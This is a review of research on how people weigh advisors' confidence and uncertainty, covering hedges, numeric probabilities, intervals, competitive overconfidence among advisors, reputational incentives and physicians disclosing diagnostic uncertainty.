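Without feedback, participants preferred advisors who agreed with them more often. They also preferred more accurate advisors in the dots task, where they had 60 trials with each advisor, but not in the dates task, where they had only 15. With feedback, they preferred the more accurate advisor, most strongly when the other advisor tended to repeat the participant's answers.

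The no-feedback results in the bottom row are harder to explain. If people judged advisors only by how often the advisors agreed with them, they should have preferred the agreeable advisor, who agreed with them 80% of the time in the dots task, over the accurate one, who agreed 63% of the time. Confidence-weighted agreement comes closer to the result, because it would favor the agreeable advisor by only 3 or 4 points if participants were 80% sure when right and 60% sure when wrong, as in the example of Carla and Dan.

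Some participants always chose the accurate advisor and others always chose the agreeable one, so the averages don't mean that individuals were indifferent. People may differ in how they judge advisors or in what they want from them. The choice mattered in practice because, in the first part of the dots experiment, advice from the accurate advisor raised participants' accuracy by about 5 points, while advice from the agreeable one lowered it by about 1.

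## Experiments on hedges, ranges and numeric probabilities

Many experiments on advisor confidence don't separate how unsure the advisor seems from how uncertain the advice is. An advisor who says "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain" sounds doubtful, while a forecaster who says "there is a 70% chance of rain" may be sure of that figure, even though both leave open whether it will rain. As a result, it is easy to mistake a preference for confident advisors for a dislike of uncertain advice.

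### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, varied the two separately in 11 experiments with 4,806 participants. In the first six, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games after reading advice on each game. According to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post about the paper, participants believed each piece of advice came from a different person, so no advisor could build a track record. The advice was always good, because the researchers took it from betting markets whose odds match results well.

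*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (Chicago Booth Review, 2020) describes research in which some advisors began with "I am not sure, but". Separately, the advice itself was either a flat prediction, such as "The Chicago Cubs will win this game," or a statement of uncertainty. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed. The table compares each wording with a flat prediction.

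| Wording | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think that the Cubs will win" | Lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am X% confident that the Cubs will win" | About the same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | The same or higher |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |

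Ranges, such as "between 197 and 217 points" for a basketball game, also did no worse than a single score.

However, the flat prediction was easy to improve on. A team with a 57% chance of winning loses 43% of the time, and baseball fans know how often favorites lose. The percentage is also more informative because it distinguishes a slight favorite from a strong one. People who accept a 57% chance in a baseball prediction may still want a definite answer from a mechanic who has just inspected their brakes.

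The result for "probably" is harder to explain, because participants didn't mark down "more likely", which is also vague. Perhaps "more likely" sounds like a comparison of the two teams, while "probably" sounds like the speaker's own hesitation, a milder version of "I'm not sure".

When making their own predictions, participants were as likely to follow advice that expressed uncertainty as advice that didn't. But the researchers didn't collect any predictions before showing the advice, so they couldn't measure how much it changed participants' predictions.

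In the last two experiments, participants chose between two advisors. When one made flat predictions and the other gave approximate chances, about 83% chose the one who gave chances, whether that advisor came first or second. An advisor who said "more likely" was also chosen more often than one who made flat predictions.

### The size of the percentage

This need not conflict with the weight-guessing experiments described earlier, in which surer advisors had more influence on people who got no feedback. Every advisor in those experiments gave a percentage, and only its size differed, whereas Gaertig and Simmons mainly compared advice that included a percentage with advice that didn't.

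In their seventh experiment, they did look at the size of the percentage, and the preference for probabilities over flat predictions grew as the probability rose. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that participants liked figures such as 73% or 85% better than figures close to 50%. Participants may not have been deferring to confidence, since a 50% chance doesn't help anyone pick a winner.

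Even a small difference in stated certainty may affect which advisor people rely on, but what the advisor predicts also matters. In an experiment from *Examining the trade-off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts* (Stavrova and Evans, 2019), 144 Americans imagined owning a clothing business and hiring two analysts to forecast its sales, one 76% certain and the other 80% certain. Participants rated whose forecast they would rely on, from 1 (definitely the less certain analyst) to 9 (definitely the more certain one).

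When the more certain analyst predicted 5% growth and the other predicted 1%, the average was 6.61. When the researchers swapped the predictions, it fell to 5.31, which did not differ reliably from the neutral point of 5. If the effects of certainty and the sales forecast are additive, the extra 4 points of certainty shifted the average by 0.96 points and the better forecast shifted it by 0.65. The more certain analyst always came second, though, so part of the 0.96 may reflect a preference for the second option.

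### Ranges around an estimate

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured the influence of uncertain advice directly by asking participants for their own predictions first. In each of 12 experiments, participants then saw an advisor's best guess, such as that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Some also saw a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the right answer. In this example, the advisor gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60 points. The advisor was a statistical model in ten of the experiments and a person in the other two.

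In most of the experiments, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's for a possible bonus. The percentages in the table show how often they chose the advisor's. In the tenth and eleventh experiments, participants could revise their predictions instead, so the table gives the weight of advice. An asterisk marks a statistically reliable difference.

| Experiment | Prediction | Participants | Best guess only | With interval |
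|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basketball points | 381 | 32.3% | 35.4% |
| 2 | Basketball points | 377 | 18.7% | 25.0%* |
| 3 | Basketball points | 376 | 10.4% | 17.5%* |
| 4 | Baseball hits | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| 5 | Baseball hits | 1,222 | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| 6 | Baseball hits (human advisor) | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4%* |
| 7 | Baseball hits | 1,205 | 30.1% | 32.4% |
| 8 | Football points | 1,156 | 35.3% | 39.1%* |
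| 9 | Football points | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1%* |
| 10 | Football points | 1,166 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 11 | Covid-19 deaths | 3,622 | 0.48 | 0.52* |
| 12 | Survey answers (human advisor) | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6%* (75% interval), 40.8%* (95% interval) |

The interval made people more likely to follow the advice in 11 of the 12 experiments, reliably in seven. The effect was small (about 3 percentage points in the sports experiments) and did little to reduce egocentric discounting. In every sports experiment that offered good advice, the advice was more accurate than participants' own predictions, but participants usually kept their predictions.

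In the fourth, fifth and sixth experiments, some participants first saw how the advisor's earlier predictions had turned out. The effect of the interval did not reliably depend on whether they had seen this record, and it did not depend on the quality of the advice. In the sixth experiment, the advisor's guesses were random numbers between 13 and 26, and participants' own predictions were better. The interval made the advice more attractive, so participants submitted the worse prediction more often.

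Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons why intervals persuade. People who understand that the future is uncertain may not believe an advisor who claims to know exactly what will happen. An interval also lets people check their own estimate. Someone who predicted 75 points and sees a range of 30 to 60 may decide that their guess was unreasonable.

The width of the interval made almost no difference in the last experiment. This is not very surprising, because a 75% interval and a wider 95% interval around the same guess can express the same belief. The researchers calculated realistic intervals, mostly from past data, so the results may not apply to an advisor who gives an absurdly wide range. Woo cites two recent papers that found no difference in how people used precise and less precise advice. The evidence that a reasonable range does no harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that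 it helps.

### "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain"

Perhaps people object to doubt only when it suggests that the speaker lacks knowledge. Researchers call uncertainty of this kind internal or epistemic, and more information can reduce it. External or aleatory uncertainty comes from chance or complexity in the world, as with the next roll of a die. The distinction can affect whether people seek advice. Woo cites research in which people who saw the stock market as predictable were more likely to seek financial advice, while those who saw it as random preferred to spread their investments.

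Løhre and Teigen (2023), in *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, tested the distinction by changing only a few words. Participants read about a chief executive choosing between two projects and a health minister choosing between two strategies. Each leader said "I am quite certain," "I am quite uncertain," "it is quite certain" or "it is quite uncertain" which option was better, and then picked one. The table shows the leaders' average competence ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

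| Experiment | Participants | "It is certain" | "I am certain" | "It is uncertain" | "I am uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259 | 4.72 | 4.93 | 4.69 | 3.82 |
| 2 | 632 | 5.23 | 5.22 | 4.10 | 3.58 |

Saying "I am uncertain" lowered ratings the most in both experiments. "It is uncertain" seemed harmless in the first but lowered ratings by more than a point in the second. The results may differ because the first experiment's rating included how difficult the decision seemed. Admitting uncertainty makes a decision seem harder, which could have hidden a loss of perceived competence.

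A third experiment, with 221 participants, found no reliable difference between the two phrases. The leader's next action mattered more than the phrase. Leaders who admitted uncertainty and gathered more information were rated 5.22, compared with 4.38 for those who chose immediately. When Løhre and Teigen combined four comparisons with 618 participants in total, "it is uncertain" had a medium-sized advantage of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.74).

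The phrases also affect how honest a leader seems. When 187 people compared two managers, they found the one who said "it is uncertain" more competent but the one who said "I am uncertain" more honest. In a survey of 301 people with management experience, 62% preferred to say "it is uncertain" rather than "I am uncertain", but 63% preferred "I am certain" to "it is certain".

These experiments were about leaders explaining their own decisions, and none measured whether anyone followed advice. Two other papers come closer to measuring that. In Teigen, Gourdon and Juanchich's *Variants of verbal uncertainty*, people found "It is uncertain that the team will win" more informative than "I am uncertain that the team will win", and were more willing to bet on it. Løhre and Teigen (2016), in *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, found that speakers seemed more knowledgeable when they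 attached a percentage to an impersonal phrase than to a personal one.

The impersonal form isn't always more effective. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, cite a 2017 study in which people trusted non-experts more when they spoke impersonally but tended to give experts more weight when they spoke personally. This could matter to physicians when they word an uncertain diagnosis.

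Whether an advisor's wording matches the type of uncertainty seems to matter little. Woo compared advisors who said "I am X% confident" with advisors who said "There is a X% chance". The first phrase suits a fact someone could look up, such as the year of a historic event, and the second suits something variable, such as a future temperature. Across five experiments, participants showed little preference for the advisor whose phrase suited the task.

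### Translating words into numbers

When an advisor uses a word like "likely" instead of a number, the judge has to guess what probability the advisor means. US intelligence agencies have an official scale that gives a range of probabilities for each of seven phrases. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how well 924 people's interpretations matched this scale. On average, interpretations matched 32% of the time when people saw only the words and 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Offering the scale through a link or a pop-up did not help much.

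People disagree most about phrases in the middle of the scale. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz in which people compared pairs of phrases. Nobody thought "almost no chance" was more likely than "will happen", but people split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely. More than half the percentages they gave were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5, so small differences between two people's figures may mean little.

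People disagree about whether "I am certain" changes the meaning of a statement, and the phrase can make a speaker seem less confident. In the first of nine studies by Teigen and Juanchich, 51% of participants said that "The child will recover in two days" meant the same as "I am certain that the child will recover in two days", and 49% said it didn't. Participants then read about two men in a pub. One said that a town was 50 miles away, and the other said he was certain that another town was 50 miles away. Most participants (58%) thought the first man was more confident. People seldom vouch for something obvious, so claiming to be certain can suggest that the matter is in dispute.

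Context can also change what "certain" means when it is applied to a quantity. In a problem about saving some of 600 lives, most people read "200 lives will be saved" as exactly 200. But "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean that any number from 200 to 600 will be saved.

Listeners may draw conclusions from whether an advisor expresses uncertainty in words or numbers. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* reports that speakers more often used words for gaps in their own knowledge and numbers for uncertainty based on frequencies. The difference shrank greatly when the uncertainty was equally precise in both cases. A listener who hears a number may therefore assume that the advisor has data, even if the advisor is guessing.

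People also combine verbal forecasts differently from numeric ones. Strueder and Windschitl's *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* builds on findings that people who hear "rather likely" from two advisors often conclude that the event is more than rather likely, while people who hear two percentages are less inclined to give an estimate more extreme than both. As when a judge and an advisor agree, a more extreme estimate makes sense only if the two forecasts rest on at least partly independent evidence, and past research suggests that people often overlook this condition.

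Words can indicate accuracy as well as numbers do if an advisor uses them consistently. Suppose Ben, from the earlier example, says "I'm sure" instead of 90% and "I think so" instead of 60%. He is still right 85% of the time when he says "I'm sure" and 55% when he says "I think so", so a judge who knows his habits can learn as much from the words as from the numbers. In the dot-counting experiments described earlier, advisors whose phrases tracked their accuracy had more influence on participants.

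"I think so" is harder to interpret when the judge doesn't know the advisor. Suppose answers given with that phrase are right 55% of the time when they come from Ben and 85% when they come from Ruth. A judge who is equally likely to be hearing either of them can expect the answer to be right only 70% of the time. The same problem arises when a language model writes "I think so". Numbers don't remove it, since a "90%" answer from Anna is less likely to be right than one from Ben. But a judge can compare "90%" with an advisor's record and correct for the difference, while "I think so" gives no exact figure to check.

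### A percentage without a speaker

A computer program has no voice or posture, and it can print "70%" next to its answer without adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure". The findings on confident manner and the penalties for hedging or saying "I am uncertain" therefore don't apply directly to the number alone.

The ten experiments in which a statistical model gave the advice are more relevant, because participants saw only text on a screen. They suggest that people don't reject a model's estimate merely because it comes with a stated uncertainty. But they compared estimates with and without an interval, so they can't show whether people follow a model more when it displays 90% confidence rather than 60%. The weight-guessing experiments did vary the percentage without showing the advisor's manner, but participants believed the advisors were people.

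A percentage also needs a label, because "70%" could describe the chance of an event, the state of the advisor's knowledge or the advisor's past accuracy. Suppose a travel app predicts that tomorrow's train will be late. The railway hasn't announced whether the train will be an express or a local, but the app estimates an 80% chance of an express. Expresses are late 75% of the time and locals are always punctual, so the chance of a delay is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Over the past year, 70% of the app's predictions have been right, though many of the predictions were about easier cases than this one.

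A delay would cost a traveler $20, but the traveler could avoid the risk by taking a $13 taxi. The table shows the result of using each of the three figures for the chance of a delay.

| What the figure describes | Figure | Apparent average cost of taking the train | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event: the train is late | 60% | $12 | Train |
| Past accuracy: the app's predictions are right | 70% | $14 | Taxi |
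| The app's knowledge: the train is an express | 80% | $16 | Taxi |

Only the first figure answers the traveler's question, and the other two would lead to an unnecessary taxi ride.

Even the correct 60% doesn't show whether it is worth waiting for the railway to announce if the train is an express or a local. If the traveler can wait, the best plan is to take a taxi when the train is an express and take the train when it is a local. This costs 0.8 × $13, or $10.40 on average, which is $1.60 less than always taking the train. If every train were late 60% of the time, the announcement would save the traveler nothing, but the app would still show 60%.

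## Experiments and field evidence on advisors who compete for clients

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers decided how confident the advisor would sound. Working advisors decide this for themselves, and many are paid only if a client picks them over a competitor. If clients prefer confident advisors, an advisor who admits doubt may lose business to one who hides it.

### Selling advice

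In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) tested whether competition makes advisors overconfident. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reprints a 2009 *New Scientist* report on what appears to be the same research. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. They could see how confident each advisor was, but not which weights the advisor had chosen.

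The more confident advisors found more buyers from the start, and advisors gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. But an advisor who narrows an estimate from "between 140 and 180 pounds" to "between 155 and 165" without learning anything new will be wrong more often.

In another experiment, each customer had only one advisor, whose advice they could buy or refuse. Advisors were still overconfident, and their overconfidence still helped them sell their advice, but it no longer escalated. Competition thus made overconfidence worse but wasn't its only cause. In a further experiment, competition also drove overconfidence when some advisors were better than others.

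Given feedback, buyers in later rounds tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Isegoria's *When Confidence Trumps Competence*, a blog post about the same game, reports that buyers tended to choose the more confident advisors even after several rounds in which those advisors had been less accurate.

This seems to conflict with the weight-guessing studies by Sah and colleagues, in which an advisor's visible record mattered much more than confidence. But each participant in those studies had a single advisor, who was always right or always wrong. Buyers in the market had to compare four advisors, whose records were probably less clear-cut.

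People may also judge an advisor's track record too generously. In three studies from *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017), participants watched advisors predict how a stock would perform. Despite repeated feedback, participants overestimated the advisors' accuracy and bet on the predictions more than the advisors' results justified.

Some clients may pay for confidence even when they know it is unrelated to ability, because they believe that confidence causes success. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly made some people confident about an upcoming math test and others doubtful. Observers knew the assignment was random but still bet money on the confident group. The two groups performed about equally well.

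Moore and Bazerman warn that such preferences can lead to a confidence "arms race" among politicians, and the same could happen among advisors. Suppose Nora is right 80% of the time and Omar 60%. If both report this accurately, a client will choose Nora. If Omar starts claiming to be 85% sure, Nora has to claim 90% to keep the client, and eventually both say they are certain. A client who then picks one at random gets the right answer 70% of the time instead of 80%, even though both advisors are as accurate as before.

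### Bluffing and self-persuasion

Van Zant (2022), in *Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)*, found that advisors expressed more overconfidence than people who made judgments in private, and continued to do so even after the recipients of their advice had penalized them for it. Van Zant attributes this to self-promotion rather than self-deception. Advisors exaggerated beyond their private beliefs when they knew others would assess their competence and they stood to gain from looking competent.

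In experiments with 688 participants in total, Schwardmann and van der Weele found that people who expected to profit from persuading others became more confident even in private, which points to self-deception. To measure private confidence, they asked participants what chance of winning would make a lottery just as appealing as a bet that paid the same prize if their intelligence-test score was among the top two in a group. Exaggerating their confidence could lower participants' chance of winning the prize.

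In the standard version of this procedure, a random draw sets the lottery's odds. Participants play the lottery if its odds are better than the probability they named, and otherwise bet on their own score. Suppose someone believes they have a 60% chance of being in the top two but says 80%. If the draw is 70%, they must bet on their score, which gives them a 60% chance of winning instead of 70%. Exaggerating can therefore only lower their chance of winning, which suggests the participants' extra confidence was sincere.

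In a 2016 draft, Schwardmann and van der Weele reported that people who expected to persuade others were 50% more overconfident than the control group and responded less to objective feedback. They also gave participants partly random feedback on their performance, which made some more confident than others by chance. They found that this extra confidence made people more persuasive in face-to-face conversations, an effect that greater ability can't explain.

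Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that participants who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their own performance. When they could gather information about how they had done, they convinced themselves by searching in ways that tended to bring good news. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

These results don't necessarily contradict Van Zant's. People may fool themselves about their general ability but still know when they are overstating a particular piece of advice. This matters for penalties because the threat of being caught can deter an advisor who is knowingly overstating, but a sincere advisor doesn't know they have anything to correct.

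### How advisors respond to being ignored

Advisors may also change how confident they sound as they gain or lose influence. In a model by the statisticians Bayarri and DeGroot, an advisor whom the client ignores should exaggerate their confidence, while a favored advisor should be cautious to protect their influence. Social rank theory instead predicts that people speak more boldly when they have higher standing.

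Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, tested these predictions with a game about a coin hidden in a black or a white urn. On each trial, a client first chose which of two advisors to follow. The advisors then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares equaled the chance that the coin was in the black urn. Each advisor named an urn and gave a confidence level from 1 to 5, and everyone saw both answers. The client then opened the urn the chosen advisor had named.

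Participants competed with a rival advisor for a client, both controlled by a computer. Fifty-eight people took part online, 29 in a laboratory and 32 in a brain scanner. They generally claimed more confidence than the grid justified, and they exaggerated more when the client was ignoring them. This fits Bayarri and DeGroot's prediction, but the difference between being ignored and being chosen was small, at 0.28 standard deviations, compared with an effect size of 1.56 for overconfidence in general. Most of the exaggeration therefore had little to do with whether the client was ignoring them at the time.

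Participants exaggerated most when the client ignored them even though they had recently done better than their rival. To estimate who was doing better, the researchers scored each answer by its confidence level, positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong. A client who compared advisors this way would reward exaggeration, because an advisor with a 70% chance of being right would average 2 points by always choosing level 5 (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5) but 0.8 by always choosing level 2.

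The same pattern appeared when people played all the roles, in 16 groups of two advisors and a client. But individuals varied widely. About a third of the participants who faced the computer tended to become more cautious when ignored, as social rank theory predicts. People who were more afraid of negative evaluation were more likely to do this, though the correlation was only 0.25.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of their overconfidence came from competition. Some of it may have come from misjudging a grid they saw only briefly. But neither problem easily explains why the same person exaggerated more when ignored.

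Advisors may also copy each other. *Blend in or stand out*, which used a variation of this game, found that participants adapted their advice to match their rival's. If advisors copy confidence as well as recommendations, one overconfident advisor could make others overconfident even if clients don't reward it.

### Why a concern for reputation doesn't ensure honesty

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows mathematically why experts' concern for their reputation often fails to keep them honest, even though clients can eventually compare their advice with the facts. "Cheap talk" means statements that the speaker can make without effort or expense. The expert in the model has no product to sell and wants only to seem well informed.

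In a simple case, an analyst receives a private clue about whether a share will rise or fall. Better analysts get more reliable clues, but the analyst doesn't know their own ability. The client hears the prediction, sees what happens to the share, and then thinks better of the analyst if the prediction was right and worse if it was wrong. The analyst therefore predicts whichever outcome seems more likely.

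Suppose clues are right 70% of the time on average, and everyone already thinks the share price has an 80% chance of rising. The analyst's clue points to a fall. The chance of a rise with a misleading clue is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the chance of a fall with a correct clue is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A rise is still more likely, with a probability of 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The analyst therefore predicts a rise whatever the clue, so the client learns nothing from the prediction.

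If everyone had thought the chance of a rise was 60%, the same clue would have made a fall more likely than a rise, and the analyst would have reported it. In this example, analysts report their clues honestly only if the initial chance of a rise is between 30% and 70%.

Real evidence also varies in strength, which makes complete honesty almost impossible. If clients took every statement at face value, experts with slightly different evidence would all make whichever statement most improved their reputations, and clients could no longer tell exactly what evidence lay behind it. Experts can therefore credibly convey only broad categories. For example, a client might be able to tell "probably up" from "probably down", but not a 70% chance from a 75% chance.

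The result isn't always overconfidence. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, experts who don't know their own ability lean toward what the client already expects, because an extreme prediction would make them look poorly informed. Experts who know their ability may instead exaggerate to look more able, since better experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs.

Under certain assumptions, competition also makes no difference in their model even if experts care about how they compare with their rivals. Radzevick and Moore, however, found that competition increased overconfidence. A likely reason for the difference is that clients in the model draw the best possible conclusions from each statement and outcome, while buyers in the experiments were too easily impressed by confidence.

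### Making it safe to say "I don't know"

Experts may not know an answer because they are incompetent or because nobody could know it. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models both possibilities, assuming that all experts want to seem competent. Competent experts learn the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise learn that it isn't. Incompetent experts learn neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable.

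Backus and Little show that checking experts' answers is never enough to make them honest when they care only about their reputation. Suppose half of all experts are competent, a quarter of questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. If everyone were honest, 43% of the experts who said "I don't know" would be competent. An expert who didn't know the answer would therefore gain by guessing. A correct guess would convince the client that the expert was competent, and a wrong guess would hurt the expert's reputation no more than saying "I don't know", because both would show only that the expert lacked the answer.

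The incentive changes if the client later learns whether the question was answerable. A competent expert already knows whether it is, while an incompetent expert risks answering an impossible question. The table shows how likely the client would be, on average, to think the expert was competent. It assumes that other experts are honest and that the client considers anyone who answers an impossible question incompetent.

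| What the client checks | Expert without an answer | Says "I don't know" | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was right | Competent or incompetent | 43% | 71% |
| Whether the question was answerable | Competent | 50% | 0% |
| Whether the question was answerable | Incompetent | 37.5% | 25% |

With the second kind of check, both types of expert do better by admitting ignorance. Incompetent experts would do better by guessing if more than a third of the questions in this example were answerable.

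Often only another expert can recognize that a question was impossible to answer. An economic consultant who says a question can't be answered with the available data may look evasive to an executive but competent to another economist. Backus and Little therefore suggest that organizations facing difficult questions may do better to have experts manage other experts than to judge experts only by results.

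### Professional forecasters and the selection of confident people

Overconfidence is also common among professionals who aren't selling their forecasts. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analyzed ten years of surveys in which financial executives predicted stock market returns and gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the actual return. Only 36% of the ranges contained it. The executives had no clients to win by answering, so competition for clients can't directly explain their overconfidence.

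Other field evidence suggests that confidence attracts an audience. Isegoria describes an analysis of how many followers forecasters gained over time. Accuracy had a small but statistically significant effect, and confidence had an effect nearly three times as large. This doesn't prove that confidence attracted the followers, because forecasters may become more confident as their audience grows, or confident forecasters may be more entertaining.

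Election results are similarly hard to interpret. Moore and Bazerman cite an analysis by Zullow and Seligman in which the more optimistic US presidential candidate won nine out of ten elections. Voters may prefer optimism, but candidates with better prospects, such as incumbents in a strong economy, also have more reason to be optimistic.

Successful advisors can be overconfident even if competition never causes anyone to exaggerate. Suppose four advisors are each right 70% of the time but honestly estimate their accuracy at 60%, 65%, 75% and 80%. Their average estimate is right, but a client who hires the most confident one gets an advisor who is overconfident by 10 points. If many clients choose this way, the advisors who stay in business will be overconfident as a group.

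The experiments on selling advice can separate these two explanations better than field data. Advisors became more precise over the rounds of a single game, so they must have changed their behavior. Among working forecasters, competition may make people more confident, but confident people may also win more clients and be more likely to enter the profession.

There is some evidence of selection for overconfidence at each stage of a career. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes an experiment by Camerer and Lovallo in which people chose whether to enter a competitive market. Even more people entered when the players had volunteered knowing that the results would depend on how well they answered trivia questions, and payoffs in those markets were negative in most rounds. The players seem to have forgotten that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good at trivia. A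 profession that attracts people who believe in their own skill may likewise start with many who overrate it.

In an online experiment with 402 Americans, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, in *Confidence, Overconfidence, and Exposure in Financial Market Decisions*, found that overconfident participants were also more inclined to express stronger opinions when predicting stock prices. The participants were not professionals and had no clients to impress.

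Employers may promote the wrong people if they mistake confidence for ability. Newcastle University's *Over-confident people deceive others* (2014) describes a study in which overconfident people seemed more talented than they were, while colleagues underestimated those who lacked confidence. The university suggests that overconfident people could therefore be more likely to reach influential positions in banks and other organizations. This effect on promotion is an inference, because the study measured what people thought of each other's ability.

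### When honest confidence pays

Whether a scoring system encourages honest confidence depends on how the advisor's pay is tied to the score. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. Under the Brier score described earlier, where lower is better, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30. A forecaster paid only on this score should therefore report honestly.

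The same score can encourage forecasters to exaggerate if only the best one gets a prize. Suppose two forecasters both believe there is a 70% chance of rain. If both say so, they tie. If one says 75% instead, that forecaster wins whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time. The other can respond by saying 80%, and this continues until both say 100%. According to the investment writer Steve LeCompte, Lichtendahl and Winkler reached a similar conclusion in a 2007 paper. In their model, forecasters rationally state extreme probabilities when their reward also depends on their rivals' accuracy.

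Telling experts they were wrong may not make them more cautious either. National Affairs' *Bias Training* summarizes research in which feedback led experts to make overly precise judgments, apparently because it threatened their self-image as experts. Self-affirmation reduced both the threat and the excess precision. The researchers also studied how baseball umpires and chief financial officers responded to feedback that contradicted their judgments.

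An advisor who exaggerates could lose business in a market where many clients resemble the reflective participants in Palmeira and Heath's experiments, who tended to distrust high confidence.

Reputation can also discourage dishonest advice when clients use it to choose their advisors. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) found little self-serving bias in laboratory experiments where clients chose this way. But when the researchers introduced disclosure, a common remedy for conflicts of interest, advisors began to give self-serving advice in a form that clients found hard to detect. These experiments are only indirect evidence about confidence, because an advisor can recommend the right option and still sound too sure of it.

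## Clinical studies of physicians who admit uncertainty

Physicians often have to advise patients before they know what is wrong. Official UK guidance tells doctors to explain this to the patient, according to *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025). The laboratory findings suggest that a doctor who does so may seem less competent, but many of those findings come from people guessing weights, sports results or share prices. Patients, by contrast, get professional advice about their own health and may never learn the right answer. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022), a review of 19 studies, reports that about a third of symptoms in primary care may never be explained.

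These studies mostly measure what people think of the physician. In some, participants report whether they would follow the advice, but none of the studies described here measures how much the advice changed a patient's mind.

### Written and video vignettes

In a vignette experiment, people read about or watch a consultation and respond as if they were the patient. Researchers can change what the physician says while keeping the rest of the consultation the same.

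Johnson, Levenkron and colleagues (1988), in *Does Physician Uncertainty Affect Patient Satisfaction?*, recruited 304 patients waiting for appointments at a hospital clinic. Each watched one of five seven-minute videos about a woman with a heart murmur who needed to know whether to take antibiotics before dental work. The videos differed in only one minute, and in all of them the physician named the heart condition and prescribed the antibiotic. On scales from 1 to 7, viewers rated their satisfaction and how unsure the physician seemed about the antibiotic.

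| What the physician did before prescribing | Satisfaction | Seemed unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no uncertainty | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Left the room briefly, showed no uncertainty | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Admitted uncertainty and left it unresolved | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Admitted uncertainty, then checked a textbook | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Admitted uncertainty, then checked a computer | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Patients were less satisfied when the physician admitted uncertainty, except that satisfaction with the computer version was not reliably lower than with the two confident versions. The largest gap, 0.6 points, was about two thirds of a standard deviation. Consulting a textbook did not improve satisfaction, even though the book confirmed that the patient needed the antibiotic. Looking something up in front of a patient may draw attention to what the physician doesn't know. The patients watched the videos in 1986, when a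 computer may have seemed more impressive than a book.

People also reacted very differently to the same video. The version they watched explained only 7% of the variation in satisfaction, while how unsure they thought the physician was explained 22%. The 22% is a correlation, and viewers who disliked the physician for other reasons may also have judged him less sure.

The satisfaction score combined 19 questions, including whether viewers would trust the doctor with their lives, whether they doubted the doctor's ability and whether they would follow the doctor's instructions. The answers were so closely related that the researchers analyzed them as one score, so the study can't show whether trust, perceived competence and willingness to follow advice changed by different amounts. The study also tested only uncertainty about treatment.

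Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018) examined these outcomes separately in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*. They randomly assigned 71 parents to read one of three accounts of a physician discussing a child's abdominal pain. The physician either said they were "not sure" of the diagnosis, listed several diseases that could be the cause, or named the most likely ones. Parents who read the "not sure" version trusted the physician less, thought the physician less competent and were less inclined to follow the physician's instructions. According to a US government summary, they were also less satisfied, but this difference does not appear in the study's abstract.

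The list and the most likely diagnoses produced similar ratings, but with about 24 parents per version, the study could easily have missed a difference. The study shows that "not sure" was worse than the other two ways of expressing uncertainty, but because no version had a confident physician, it does not show that either was as good as a firm diagnosis.

A written account also leaves readers to imagine the physician's manner, which may matter more than the words. In *Effects of communication about uncertainty and oncologist gender on the physician-patient relationship*, Blanch-Hartigan, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) showed former cancer patients in the Netherlands videos of an oncologist who conveyed high or low uncertainty, either in words or through manner. An unsure manner reduced trust and made viewers more inclined to seek a second opinion, while unsure words had no reliable effect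 on either. A physician who calmly says "I'm not sure" may therefore lose less trust than one who gives a firm diagnosis hesitantly.

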